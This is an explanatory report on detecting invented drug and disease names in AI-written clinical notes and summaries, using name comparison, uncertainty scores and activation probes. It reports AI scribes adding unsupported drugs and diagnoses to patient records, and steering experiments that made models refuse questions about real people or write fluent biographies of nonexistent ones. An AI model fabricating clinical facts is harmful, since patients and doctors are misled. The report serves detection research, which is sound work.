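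The tool uses language models through Mellea, an IBM framework in which programmers write rules for the output and the software retries until the output satisfies them. Such rules can ensure that every extracted citation has a volume and a page, but a correctly formatted answer can still be wrong. The developers tested the tool on 26 public court filings that contained false citations, and each document took about eight minutes. The announcement describes the tool's checks as accurate but does not report recall or a false positive rate. The developers have released their test data, so other researchers can measure both.

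## Finding names that a clinical note or summary has added

Finding a real drug that a model has added to a clinical note or summary requires comparing the text with its source, such as a transcript of the consultation, the patient's record or a trial report, because a lookup would only confirm that the drug exists. The problem is most pressing for AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. Gefen (2026), in *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*, describes a patient who agreed to AI transcription and later found a mention of the mushrooms, which she had never taken, in a medical letter.

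### Comparing the two sets of names

The check has four steps:

1. Extract the drug and disease names from the source and from the model's text.
2. Normalise both lists with a medical vocabulary, so that a brand name and its generic name count as the same drug.
3. Remove from the model's list every name that is also on the source's list.
4. Sort what remains into synonyms, justified inferences and additions.

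Suppose a woman tells her doctor that her knee hurts on the stairs. She takes metformin, and Panadol for the pain. The doctor examines the knee, blames wear and tear, tells her to keep taking the Panadol and refers her to a physiotherapist. An AI scribe then drafts this note: "Type 2 diabetes. Osteoarthritis of the knee. Takes metformin and paracetamol. Plan: continue paracetamol, start naproxen, refer to physiotherapy."

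The consultation contains two names, metformin and Panadol, and the note contains five. Normalising turns Panadol into paracetamol, so the third step removes both drugs from the note's list. Three names remain:

| Name left over | Basis in the consultation | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Osteoarthritis | The doctor's "wear and tear" | Synonym |
| Type 2 diabetes | The patient takes metformin | Justified inference |
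| Naproxen | None | Addition |

The vocabulary probably has no entry for "wear and tear", so a person or a language model has to recognise the synonym. The diabetes is a reasonable but uncertain inference, worth confirming in the patient's record, because doctors also prescribe metformin for polycystic ovary syndrome. Nothing in the consultation supports the naproxen, and a doctor who signed the note without noticing it would be recording a new prescription.

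Subtracting the note's names from the source's also finds names that the note omitted. If the scribe had written "metoprolol" for metformin, metoprolol would be among the added names and metformin among the omitted ones. A pair like that suggests that the scribe swapped one drug for another.

The check gives a false alarm if the extraction tool misses a name in the source but finds it in the note. Extraction tools can miss even common drugs. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, searched an index of drugs and diseases that software had extracted from PubMed abstracts. The search found no abstracts for pembrolizumab or bevacizumab, two widely used cancer drugs, partly because the software handled brand and generic variants poorly. A simple safeguard is to search the source for the exact text of each unmatched name.

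If the scribe can read the patient's record, its note has to be compared with the record as well as the conversation. Otherwise, the check will flag every old diagnosis in the note that nobody mentioned aloud.

A more serious weakness is that the check ignores how each text uses a name. If the patient denies having asthma and the note lists asthma, the name is in both texts and the check removes it. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and found a similar error. In a test scenario described in SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026), a clinician suggested a thumb spica, a rigid splint, but then chose a wrist brace, and one scribe's note recorded the spica as applied. Someone has to read the sentences around each shared name to catch errors like this.

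### How often clinical notes contain additions

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had doctors compare notes with transcripts sentence by sentence on CREOLA, a platform they built for this purpose. They tried 18 configurations of prompts and processing steps on 25 consultations each, which gave 450 notes. Two doctors reviewed every note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

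| | Sentences affected | Rate | Major | Minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 191 of 12,999 in the notes | 1.47% | 84 (44%) | 107 (56%) |
| Omissions | 1,712 of 49,590 in the transcripts | 3.45% | 286 (17%) | 1,426 (83%) |

The hallucination rate looks less reassuring when counted per note. The average note had about 29 sentences, so there were 0.42 hallucinated sentences per note.

The study doesn't count added drug or disease names separately. Most are probably among the 82 of 191 hallucinations it classes as fabrications, meaning information with no basis in the transcript. That would put added names in at most about 0.6% of sentences, although some of the 20 hallucinations that speculated about a cause may also have added a disease. Another 56 hallucinations negated a clinically relevant fact, and comparing names would miss most of these. The remaining 33 mixed unrelated topics.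 Major hallucinations were most common in the plan section of the note, where an added drug can become a prescription.

The overall rate also averages results from very different configurations. In one, the model extracted a list of facts from the transcript, then wrote the note from that list. Its 25 notes had 54 hallucinations, more than a quarter of the total. A configuration with a structured prompt and no extraction step had nine hallucinations, and a later version of that prompt produced one major hallucination. In a separate comparison, clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions.

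All of this work used a 2023 version of GPT-4 and mock consultations. The researchers were employees of Tortus AI, whose product supplied the starting prompts, so an independent test would be valuable.

Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, studied a scribe in use with real patients. In July and August 2024, doctors at the University of California, Davis reviewed 356 of their own draft notes. They found hallucinations, defined as made-up information that nobody had discussed, in 41 notes (11.5%). They rated the danger of each on a scale from 0 (negligible) to 5, and all 41 scored at least 1:

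| Severity | Notes with a hallucination |
|---|---|
| 5 (most severe) | 3 |
| 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 14 |
| 2 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 |

Added names are again not counted separately, but several of the published examples contain them. One note wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes, and another added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain. Doctors gave both a 4. They gave a 3 to a note that put a patient on methadone and to one with an unsupported history of osteoporosis.

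The true rate may be higher than 11.5%, because the doctors checked the notes from memory, typically about four hours after the visit, rather than comparing each sentence with a transcript. They also reported "accidental inclusions" in 33 notes, where the scribe misused something someone had actually said. In one, it listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. Comparing the names in a note with those in the transcript can find hallucinations but not these errors, because the misused names are in the transcript too.

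Tests in Ontario, Canada, covered more products. According to *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds*, nine of 20 approved scribes hallucinated patient information and 12 recorded information incorrectly. CP24 (2026) reports that most of the systems recorded a different drug from the one prescribed in the test conversation. These figures count products with at least one error, so they don't show how often a typical note is wrong.

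Sources also disagree about how old the findings are. A consultant quoted by Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) objected that the evaluation was several years old and that newer scribes are better, while the C.D. Howe Institute (2026) describes the findings as applying to tools in use through summer 2025.

*Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six scribes for primary care and observed no errors in names, although none was consistently free of other errors. However, Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that the patient organisation Healthwatch England found scribes making errors in drug names and diagnoses. England's health service uses 27 such products, and none is regulated as a medical device.

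### Summaries of trials and textbooks

A trial summary is easier to check than a consultation note because its source is a written record with fixed fields. Williams asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to summarise 200 completed trials from ClinicalTrials.gov. Each model wrote separate summaries of each trial for doctors, patients and insurers, giving 1,800 in total. Williams prompted the models to use only the trial record and to acknowledge missing data.

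One person scored 51 of the outputs on six aspects of faithfulness, from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). The lowest average, 1.55, was for unsupported claims. For 51 whole-number scores to average 1.55, between 23 and 37 of them must be 1s, so between 45% and 73% of the outputs contained a clear unsupported claim, in that person's judgement. Unsupported claims also include other additions, such as a mechanism of action that the source doesn't mention, and Williams doesn't report how many involved an added drug or disease.

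Williams scored all 1,800 summaries with an entailment model, which estimates the probability that the source supports a given sentence. These scores barely correlated with the human scores for unsupported claims (−0.058). Williams explains that a plausible addition doesn't contradict the record, so it may score as well as a supported sentence. But the entailment model may just have been too weak. It was small, and its average support scores were only 0.16 to 0.25 even though many sentences must have come from the record. With only 51 outputs, the true correlation could also be modest rather than near zero.

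A drug name that is absent from the record is much easier to detect than an unsupported sentence, so comparing names might find some of what the entailment model missed. Williams didn't test this. Giving the models related PubMed abstracts raised the average entailment score by only 0.0125. That score doesn't track unsupported claims, so the gain isn't evidence that the models added fewer of them.

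Models also add unsupported details when the source is a single paragraph. In *Quantifying Hallucinations in Language Language Models on Medical Textbooks*, Colelough, Bartels and Demner-Fushman (2026) gave Llama-70B-Instruct passages from medical textbooks and had it write a question and answer from each. Annotators with medical training checked the results against the passages, and 1,090 of 5,543 answers (19.7%) counted as hallucinated. The paper also reports that 98.8% of the answers were fully plausible, but that figure comes from ratings of the answers' relevance to general practice.

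The study counts irrelevant answers and failures to follow instructions as hallucinations, so the 19.7% isn't a rate of added names either. Lists seem especially prone to additions and gaps. In a second experiment, eight models listed the contraindications to metformin, and six left out true ones or added unsupported ones.

### Detectors that recognise writing style

Some detectors classify a whole answer as true or fabricated instead of comparing names. Many of them score well on published tests, but *MEDFABRIC* (Kwok, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that a detector can do so without checking any facts.

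MedHallu is a collection of medical questions in which people wrote the true answers and a language model wrote the false ones. A classifier that used only features of style, such as sentence length and punctuation, separated the true answers from the false ones with 80% accuracy, where chance is 50%. One that used only word choice reached 88%. Both could succeed by recognising which answers a model had written.

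To remove this clue, Kwok and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the true answers and then make a false version of each by changing a small detail, such as replacing TNF-α with IL-6, another signalling protein. On the 646 pairs in the resulting collection, MedFabric, the same kinds of classifier were between 31% and 56% accurate. The lowest figures are worse than chance, probably because the training data often contained a nearly identical answer with the opposite label.

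The two collections differed in more than style. MedFabric's false answers are much closer in wording to the true ones, and Kwok and colleagues kept only those that GPT-4o had mistaken for the truth. An intermediate test gives a better idea of the effect of style. The classifiers reached about 70% to 72% when the true answers kept their original human wording and the false ones came from MedFabric. A fair test of a detector for clinical notes should therefore take its true and false sentences from the same writer, for example from notes that a single scribe wrote and doctors have marked.

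Kwok and colleagues also tested language models as detectors, with different evidence. They report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for true and fabricated answers, each of which combines precision and recall. Random guessing scores about 50 on this collection, and giving every answer the same label scores 33.3.

| Evidence given to the detector | GPT-4o | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| The correct passage | 91.3 | 71.1 |
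| A passage found by search | 89.5 | 68.2 |
| None | 60.2 | 57.4 |
| A wrong passage | 47.2 | 35.0 |

The paper's summary reports a fall from 91% to 35%, but those figures come from different models. GPT-4o fell to 47%. Both models still did worse with a wrong passage than with none. A scribe's note has an obvious correct source, so it should be one of the easier cases, as long as the software retrieves the right patient's record and the right visit.

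One detector with access to the correct passage caught 77% of changed numbers, 66% of swapped names and terms, and 59% of flipped negations. Comparing names wouldn't help with the negations, but it could catch swapped names that such a detector misses. If a summary swapped in IL-6, for example, IL-6 would remain after removing every name that also appears in the passage, unless the passage mentioned it elsewhere.

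### When the transcript is wrong

All these comparisons assume that the transcript is accurate. If the speech recognition software adds a drug that nobody mentioned and the scribe copies it into the note, the name appears in both texts and the check does not flag it.

Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, measured how often OpenAI's transcription software, Whisper, invents text. They tested it on more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken, and 38% of these inventions were harmful, for example because they added violence or false associations. In one case Whisper added "hyperactivated antibiotics", a medication that doesn't exist and that a vocabulary lookup should flag.

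Inventions were more common in recordings with long pauses, which also occur often in consultations, for example while a doctor examines the patient. Newer versions also invent text from silence and background noise. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 test by Barański and colleagues in which Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of recordings without speech. That figure isn't comparable with the earlier 1%, because every recording in the 2025 test should have given an empty transcript. Other products may have the same fault, since *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out that developers have trained other speech models on Whisper's transcripts.

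*CrisperWhisper* (2024) ran its own modified version of Whisper on the recordings in which Koenecke and colleagues had found inventions. This version produced no harmful inventions, although it repeated itself on 10 recordings.

Misheard drug names can also be transcribed as ordinary words. In a Dutch cardiology clinic described in *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, a scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg" (plant care) and the heart drug nebivolol into a statement that the patient reported no fun. If the transcript contains such an error, there is no drug name to extract from either the transcript or the note.

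Comparing the transcript with the patient's medication list can reveal invented and misheard drug names. A drug that appears only in the transcript may be a new prescription or an invention, and one that appears only on the list may have been misheard or may not have come up. The recording can settle either case if the clinic has kept it.

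## Detecting invented names from the model's own uncertainty and activations

Every check so far compares a name with something outside the model, such as a register or a patient's record. Other methods use only a model. They measure the probability it gives a name, check whether it gives the same name when asked again, or examine its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. These methods need no lookup when they run, so some can flag a name while the model is still writing. But they mostly measure how familiar a name is to a model, and a real drug can be as unfamiliar as an invented one.

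### Token probability

A language model writes in tokens, the words or fragments of words to which it assigns probabilities. The simplest uncertainty score for a token is

score = −ln p

where p is the probability of the token in the text. A token with a probability of 0.9 scores about 0.1, and one with a probability of 0.05 scores about 3. A related score, entropy, is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens. To score a whole name, you can average the scores of its tokens or take the highest.

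A model can assign a low probability to a real name when several names would fit. After "common painkillers include", it may divide its probability among ibuprofen, aspirin and naproxen, even though all three are correct. It can also assign a high probability to parts of an invented name, because names follow patterns. Once a model has written the first letters of an invented statin, the ending "-statin" may be almost guaranteed.

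Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) tested five such scores in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* Their dataset, HalluEntity, contains 157 biographies written by ChatGPT and divided into 18,785 "entities", 15% of which are labelled as hallucinated. The labels come from an earlier dataset that split each biography into single facts and marked them true or false. GPT-4o matched these facts to the words of the biography, and the researchers corrected its matches.

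HalluEntity uses "entity" loosely, for phrases such as "strategic thinking" and even words such as "he". It also counts a real name as hallucinated if the fact is wrong. In the paper's example, ChatGPT gave a man's birthplace as Ramos Mejia, a real town in Argentina where he was not born. The dataset therefore tests detection of misattributed names as well as fabricated ones.

These are the results with the model Llama3-8B, at the threshold that best balances precision and recall:

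| Score | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.57 | 18% | 74% |
| Entropy | 0.57 | 17% | 86% |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.57 | 15% | 100% |
| SAR | 0.67 | 26% | 51% |
| Focus | 0.78 | 38% | 66% |

The first three methods are hardly better than chance. Claim-conditioned probability, which checks whether the likely alternatives to a token would change the meaning, found every hallucinated entity only by flagging nearly everything. SAR gives more weight to tokens whose removal changes the sentence's meaning. Focus scores only names and other keywords, adjusts for rare words, and raises a word's score if the earlier words it depends on were uncertain.

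Yeh and colleagues repeated the test with 17 models, and Focus did best in every model family. The choice of score mattered more than the choice of model. Using a larger model from the same family usually made little difference, although Focus's AUC rose by 0.12 with the larger Gemma 2 model.

Focus still flagged many correct names, such as the film title "A Bronx Tale", because its underlying token scores are often high for names of any kind. Token probability also made the early words in a sentence look the most uncertain, although only 9% of the first six words were hallucinated, compared with 36% of the last six. All five scores did badly on biographies with few errors.

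ChatGPT wrote the biographies and was not one of the 17 models, so the scores measure how improbable its text was under a different model. ChatGPT's own probabilities might have given better or worse results.

### Repeated sampling and semantic entropy

Another way to measure uncertainty is to have the model answer several times and see whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy first groups the answers by meaning, so that two names for the same drug count as one answer. It is then

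H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c and the sum runs over all the groups. If every answer means the same, H is 0.

To apply this to a name in a long text, Obeso and colleagues cut the text off just before the name and had the model continue it ten times. GPT-4.1 then judged which continuations had the same meaning. With ten continuations, H can't exceed ln 10, or about 2.30. Four illustrative cases show how the score can succeed or fail:

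| Ten continuations | Semantic entropy | Is the name real? |
|---|---|---|
| "Paracetamol" five times, "acetaminophen" five times | 0 | Yes |
| Ten different real trials of one drug | 2.30 | Yes |
| Four invented paper titles, given 4, 3, 2 and 1 times | 1.28 | No |
| The same invented software package ten times | 0 | No |

Sampling gives the intended result in the first and third cases. In the second, the model could have named any of ten real trials, so a correct name gets the highest possible score. Sampling can't detect the fourth case, in which the model repeats an invention consistently. This case is common, as Spracklen and colleagues found with package names.

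Semantic entropy works better on short answers than on long ones. A trivia question has one right answer, so disagreement between sampled answers suggests an error, but a paragraph about a disease can continue correctly in many ways. For Llama-3.3-70B, Obeso and colleagues report an AUC of 0.81 on trivia questions, 0.71 on long factual answers and 0.60 on answers to medical prompts. The method is also slow, because it generates ten more continuations for every name and uses a second model to compare them.

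### Asking the model about its own answer

If a model cites a real paper from memory, it should also be able to name the authors. *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, 2023) uses this idea to check references without a database. The method is to ask the model direct or indirect questions about a reference and compare the answers. Models including GPT-4 often gave inconsistent author lists for invented references and often recalled the right authors for real ones. The questions should go in new conversations, because otherwise the model can copy the authors from its earlier answer.

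This check probably raises many false alarms, because models often invent co-authors for real papers, as Topaz and colleagues found. Comparing only the first author should reject fewer real papers.

Asking a model directly whether it has made something up works less well in long text. Obeso and colleagues showed models a sentence from their own earlier answer and asked whether it contained a hallucination. The AUC was 0.81 to 0.89 for trivia answers but only 0.58 to 0.68 for long-form answers, and training the models on this question helped very little.

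A model's probabilities can contain information that its wording doesn't. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) tested a classical Chinese language model on 92 historical events. Its perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to the model, was 2.39 times as high for fabricated events as for real ones. Yet the model expressed doubt more often on questions it could answer than on those it couldn't, apparently because doing so is a rhetorical convention in classical texts. Phrases such as "possibly" or "it is said" are therefore poor evidence that a name is invented.

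### Internal features for known and unknown names

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called the token's activations. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) searched these numbers for patterns that separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite the activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large set, many of which have a recognisable meaning.

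The team took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, an open database, and tested two Gemma 2 models on facts about them. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. For each feature, the team then calculated

separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

and the reverse for features that respond to unknown names. The best features worked for all four types of name and were in the middle layers. In the smaller model, one feature was active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", while another was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

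Changing these features changed the model's answers. The smaller model normally declined to answer some of the 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature raised refusals to almost 100% and also made the model decline a question about a famous basketball player. Removing that feature from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it led the model to invent details about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

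The team found the features in the base models, which have not yet been trained as chatbots. Chat training therefore seems to have connected an existing signal to the decision to refuse. The features also affected the parts of the model that retrieve facts, which gave less weight to the name when the team strengthened the unknown-name feature.

The names in this experiment were all real ones from Wikidata, and "unknown" meant only that the model had the facts about them wrong. The unknown-name features were also more active on 283 real songs released after the models' training data ended. A detector based on such a feature would probably flag newly approved drugs as well as invented ones.

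### Training a probe on labelled text

You can train a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, on examples of right and wrong names, instead of searching for a feature. Obeso and colleagues did this for long answers. They wrote more than 20,000 prompts on subjects such as medicine, law and history, including some that asked for references, and told several open models to include as many specific details as possible. Claude Sonnet 4, with web search, then picked out the entities in the answers and labelled each one. A program discarded any entity that didn't appear word for word in the answer, in case Claude had invented it.

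A person who independently labelled 50 entities from the models' answers agreed with Claude on 84%. Suppose 30% of the entities in a text are wrong. With the recall (80.6%) and false positive rate (15.8%) from the team's test with planted errors, the share of "hallucinated" labels that are correct is

0.30 × 0.806 / (0.30 × 0.806 + 0.70 × 0.158) ≈ 0.69

so nearly a third of the examples that teach the probe what an error looks like would be sound entities.

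The probe itself is very simple. For each token, it calculates

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the token's list of activations at one layer, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and adds b. The function σ then converts the total into a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the token belongs to a wrong entity. The layer is about 95% of the way through the model. The highest token score in a name becomes the score for the whole name.

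Training labels can cover more than the actual mistake. In "born in 2002", for example, only the final "02" may be wrong. If every token in the phrase had to score high, the probe would learn to treat "born in" as a sign of error. The span-maximum loss therefore uses only the highest-scoring token in each labelled phrase. One high score is enough for a wrong entity, but every token in a correct one has to score low. Training starts with every token separately, which makes its early stages more stable, and gradually shifts to the span maximum.

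A second version adds low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights in the layers before the probe. Training adjusts them together with the probe so that the activations separate right from wrong entities more clearly. But the adapters also affect what the model writes, and in Llama-3.1-8B they lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 70.9% to 63.4%. Penalising changes in the model's word probabilities prevented this loss, with a score of 71.2%, and barely affected detection, with an AUC of 0.890 compared with 0.894 without the penalty.

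### How well the probes work

The main results for Llama-3.3-70B compare the two probes with uncertainty scores. Recall is the share of entities labelled as wrong that each method flags when it also flags 10% of the other entities.

| Method | Long factual answers: AUC | Recall | Medical prompts: AUC | Recall | Trivia: AUC | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.71 | 30% | 0.64 | 24% | 0.81 | 50% |
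| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.60 | 26% | 0.81 | 55% |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.87 | 65% | 0.95 | 86% |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 72% | 0.91 | 71% | 0.98 | 95% |

The trivia results are probably inflated, because the test kept only questions that the model answered correctly in all five attempts or in none. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained only on trivia also had an AUC about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers.

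The medical prompts come from HealthBench, a set of health questions that the team kept out of training. The probe did as well on them as on general subjects, while the uncertainty scores did worse. But 71% is not the recall for invented drugs and diseases, because the instructions to Claude listed people, organisations, places, dates, quantities and references, but not drugs or diseases. Claude did label some biomedical terms, such as the enzyme HMG-CoA reductase, but the paper gives no separate results for them. The figure also covers misattributed names, since the instructions told Claude to reject a real name if it was wrong in its sentence.

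All these figures measure agreement with Claude's labels, including the mistaken ones. When Claude Opus 4 labelled a sample of 224 answers instead, the AUC rose by only about 0.01, so the results don't depend much on which model did the labelling. But both models could make the same errors, for example on facts that a web search can't easily confirm.

### Reading another model's text

You need a model's weights to read its activations, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the weights of their leading models. You can instead pass the finished text through an open model and apply a probe to that model's activations. When Obeso and colleagues tried this with five open models, the AUC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when a model processed its own text.

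Larger models were better detectors, and text from larger models was harder to check. One likely reason is that a larger model's answer can include correct details that a small model hasn't learned. A probe on a small model may therefore flag obscure names that a leading model got right.

In *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, Han, Band and colleagues (2025) also had smaller open models read other models' text. Their probes performed about as well as methods based on repeated sampling in tests on models of up to 405 billion parameters, and used up to 100 times less computation.

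*Grounding Probes* (2026) uses an open "observer" model to find statements that a source text doesn't support, a task closer to checking a clinical summary against a record than to detecting invented names. Its probe had an AUC of 0.894 on RAGTruth, a collection of model answers based on supplied documents. But the probe's F1 fell to about 0.40 for two models that hallucinated in only about 10% of their answers. The paper makes no claim about medical text.

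### Stopping or correcting an answer

Because a probe scores each token as the model writes it, a program can stop the answer as soon as a score gets too high and replace it with "I don't know". Obeso and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, with a threshold of 0.5. They report how many questions each model attempted and how many of those it got right. Multiplying the two gives the results as shares of all questions:

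| Model | Correct, without probe | Correct, with probe | Wrong, without probe | Wrong, with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21.2% | 9.6% | 54.9% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 5.5% | 2.9% | 24.0% | 4.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.4% | 2.1% | 54.4% | 7.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4.4% | 1.3% | 75.0% | 9.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.0% | 1.1% | 8.1% | 1.1% |

The probe removed 80–87% of the wrong answers, but also 46–71% of the correct ones. Even with the probe, about half of Llama-3.3-70B's remaining answers were wrong. The team considers this trade-off impractical for ordinary use. It may be more acceptable if a high score triggers a lookup instead of a refusal, because flagging a correct name would then add only a short delay.

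In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the company Goodfire had the model reconsider instead of stopping. They used Google's Gemma 3 12B and built on the prompts of Obeso and colleagues. One probe finds the claims in the text, and a second estimates whether each is wrong. If the second probe's score is high, the model must decide whether to keep, withdraw or correct the claim. Further probes rate these responses, and their ratings serve as rewards for training the model.

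The second probe had an AUC of 0.94 when the researchers supplied the exact position of each claim. In live use, the first probe had to find the claims, and the two together had a precision of 85% and a recall of 56%. These figures can't be compared directly with an AUC, but they give a more realistic idea of how many errors such a system misses.

The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Training the model accounted for 10 percentage points of this, and correcting individual claims for 13. The other 35 points came from leaving the corrections in the text, which made the model more accurate in what it wrote next. The number of claims per answer fell only from about 64 to 59, so the model didn't achieve the reduction by saying much less. Gemini 2.5 Pro provided both the training labels and the grades in the final test, so the test wouldn't have revealed any kind of claim it consistently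 misjudged.

### Probes tested on fabricated names

Most of these studies mix invented names with wrong facts about real ones. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested invented names separately. Its dataset has 1,200 real Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities, from famous to obscure, and 240 invented names of similar length. A probe reads the model's activations at the end of a question such as "Who is X?", before the model starts its answer.

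| Model | Probe AUC | Semantic entropy AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| PLLuM-12B | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.86 | 0.48 |

A classifier that used only the spelling of the names reached 0.79, so the invented names were spelled somewhat differently from real ones. The probes did better by 0.07 to 0.15, but spelling may still account for part of their success. For Bielik and PLLuM, two families of models with extra training in Polish, the probe's score for a name also rose with the name's popularity on Wikipedia, so obscure real people looked more like invented ones.

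The user supplied the invented names in this test, so the results show whether models accept false names more than whether they fabricate them. Gemma declined to answer in 246 of 400 responses about invented names, but also in 533 of 1,200 about real ones. The other three models in the table never declined, even though their activations separated real from invented names well. For these models, a probe could provide a warning that is missing from the answer.

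Brzezinka also repeated the central experiment of Ferrando and colleagues on Gemma-4-12B, with a simpler method. Shifting the activations towards "unfamiliar" raised the refusal rate for well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Shifting them the other way lowered the rate for obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model then wrote fluent biographies of people who don't exist. Each group had only 42 athletes, but the effects were very large.

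Recognising a name is different from knowing facts about it. Semantic entropy predicted wrong answers about real people and cities more consistently than the probe did. Its AUC was between 0.76 and 0.81 on all four models, while the probe's ranged from 0.72 to 0.91 on the three models that never declined to answer. The two methods could complement each other, since the probe measures how familiar the name is and semantic entropy measures how stable the answer is.

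### Why probes need examples of the right kind

References are a useful test of how far a probe generalises, because each one contains several types of information. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) checked every field of 108,000 references from nine models against OpenAlex, with a web search for doubtful cases. They then trained a separate probe for each field on the activations of Qwen2.5-32B. Each probe had an AUC between 0.81 and 0.92 on its own field. When a probe was tested on a different field, such as a probe for authors on titles, the AUC was between 0.46 and 0.59, close to chance.

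Some of these probes may depend on superficial clues. The probe for years worked best at the second of the model's 64 layers, where the model has done very little processing, so the probe may have learned only which years tend to be wrong.

The broader probes of Obeso and colleagues performed about equally well on people, dates and organisations, perhaps because they were trained on a mixture of all these types, while each of Chen and colleagues' probes was trained on only one. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) supports this explanation. In its tests of six subject areas and five models, classifiers trained on the activity of individual neurons did worse outside the area they were trained on. A probe for invented drugs should therefore have both real and invented drug names among its training examples, but none of these studies tested such a probe.

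*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) finds that the activations for true and false answers differ mainly in their averages, so a simple linear probe works as well as a more complicated one and can be retrained for a new subject with few examples. The tests covered models of up to 70 billion parameters. However, the finding doesn't directly apply to text that a model is writing freely, which is where most invented names occur.

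Very high scores in such studies deserve suspicion. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports AUCs of at least 0.997 for probes on quantised models, which store their weights less precisely to save memory. The probes were tested on HaluEval-QA, a set of questions with true and false answers. ChatGPT wrote the false answers and people wrote the true ones, so a probe could succeed by recognising the writing style, as detectors did on MedHallu. On the harder TruthfulQA, the AUC was between 0.90 and 0.93.

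### Familiar names in the wrong place

Probes have the most difficulty with false statements built from familiar parts. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of hallucination. In the first, the model has learned nothing relevant and produces something without a basis, and its activations differ from those for true statements. In the second, the model follows a strong but misleading association from its training text, and its activations largely overlap with those for true statements because it is recalling something it learned.

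An invented trial of an invented drug would probably belong to the first kind, so a probe has a reasonable chance of detecting it. But suppose a model describes a little-known statin trial and gives it the name of a famous one. The name, the drug and the condition are all familiar, and they often appear together in the training text. Only the link between the name and the trial described is wrong, so there may be no unusual activation for the probe to detect. Obeso and colleagues list false relations between real entities as a core limitation of their method. Finding this kind of error still requires comparing the text with the trial's record.

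## Combining checks and setting thresholds

No check described so far catches every invented name, and each flags some real ones. Running several in sequence removes many of the false alarms. Putting the cheap checks first also saves time and money, because the expensive ones then have fewer names to process.

### The order of the checks

A sensible order for most texts is:

1. Test the format and check digit of every identifier.
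2. If the text has a source, such as a transcript or a patient's record, search the source for each name.
3. If you can run an open model on the text, score each name with a probe.
4. Look up the doubtful names in the register for their type, and compare the record with the text.
5. Search a second source for any name that the first one lacks.
6. Ask a person to judge whatever remains.

Checking whether a cited document supports the text also belongs near the end. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) describes a tool that looks up a manuscript's references and then tests its claims against the cited papers. A first run takes up to 30 minutes, mostly because of the claim checks.

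With three checks, the average cost per name is

cost = c₁ + b₁c₂ + b₁b₂c₃

where c is the cost of each check and b is the share of names that it passes on. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) applies this formula to detecting wrong answers. The first check was free and settled 57% of queries, so the sequence cost about 72% as much as running every check on every query.

A correct check digit shouldn't exempt an identifier from the lookup. Skipping the later checks for names with low probe scores is riskier, because any fabricated names that the probe missed would then go unchecked.

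### A worked example

Suppose a collection of texts contains 10,000 names, of which 200 (2%) are invented. Suppose also that the probe has a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 10%, roughly what Obeso and colleagues measured on long answers. It would flag 140 invented names and 980 real ones, so its precision would be 12.5%.

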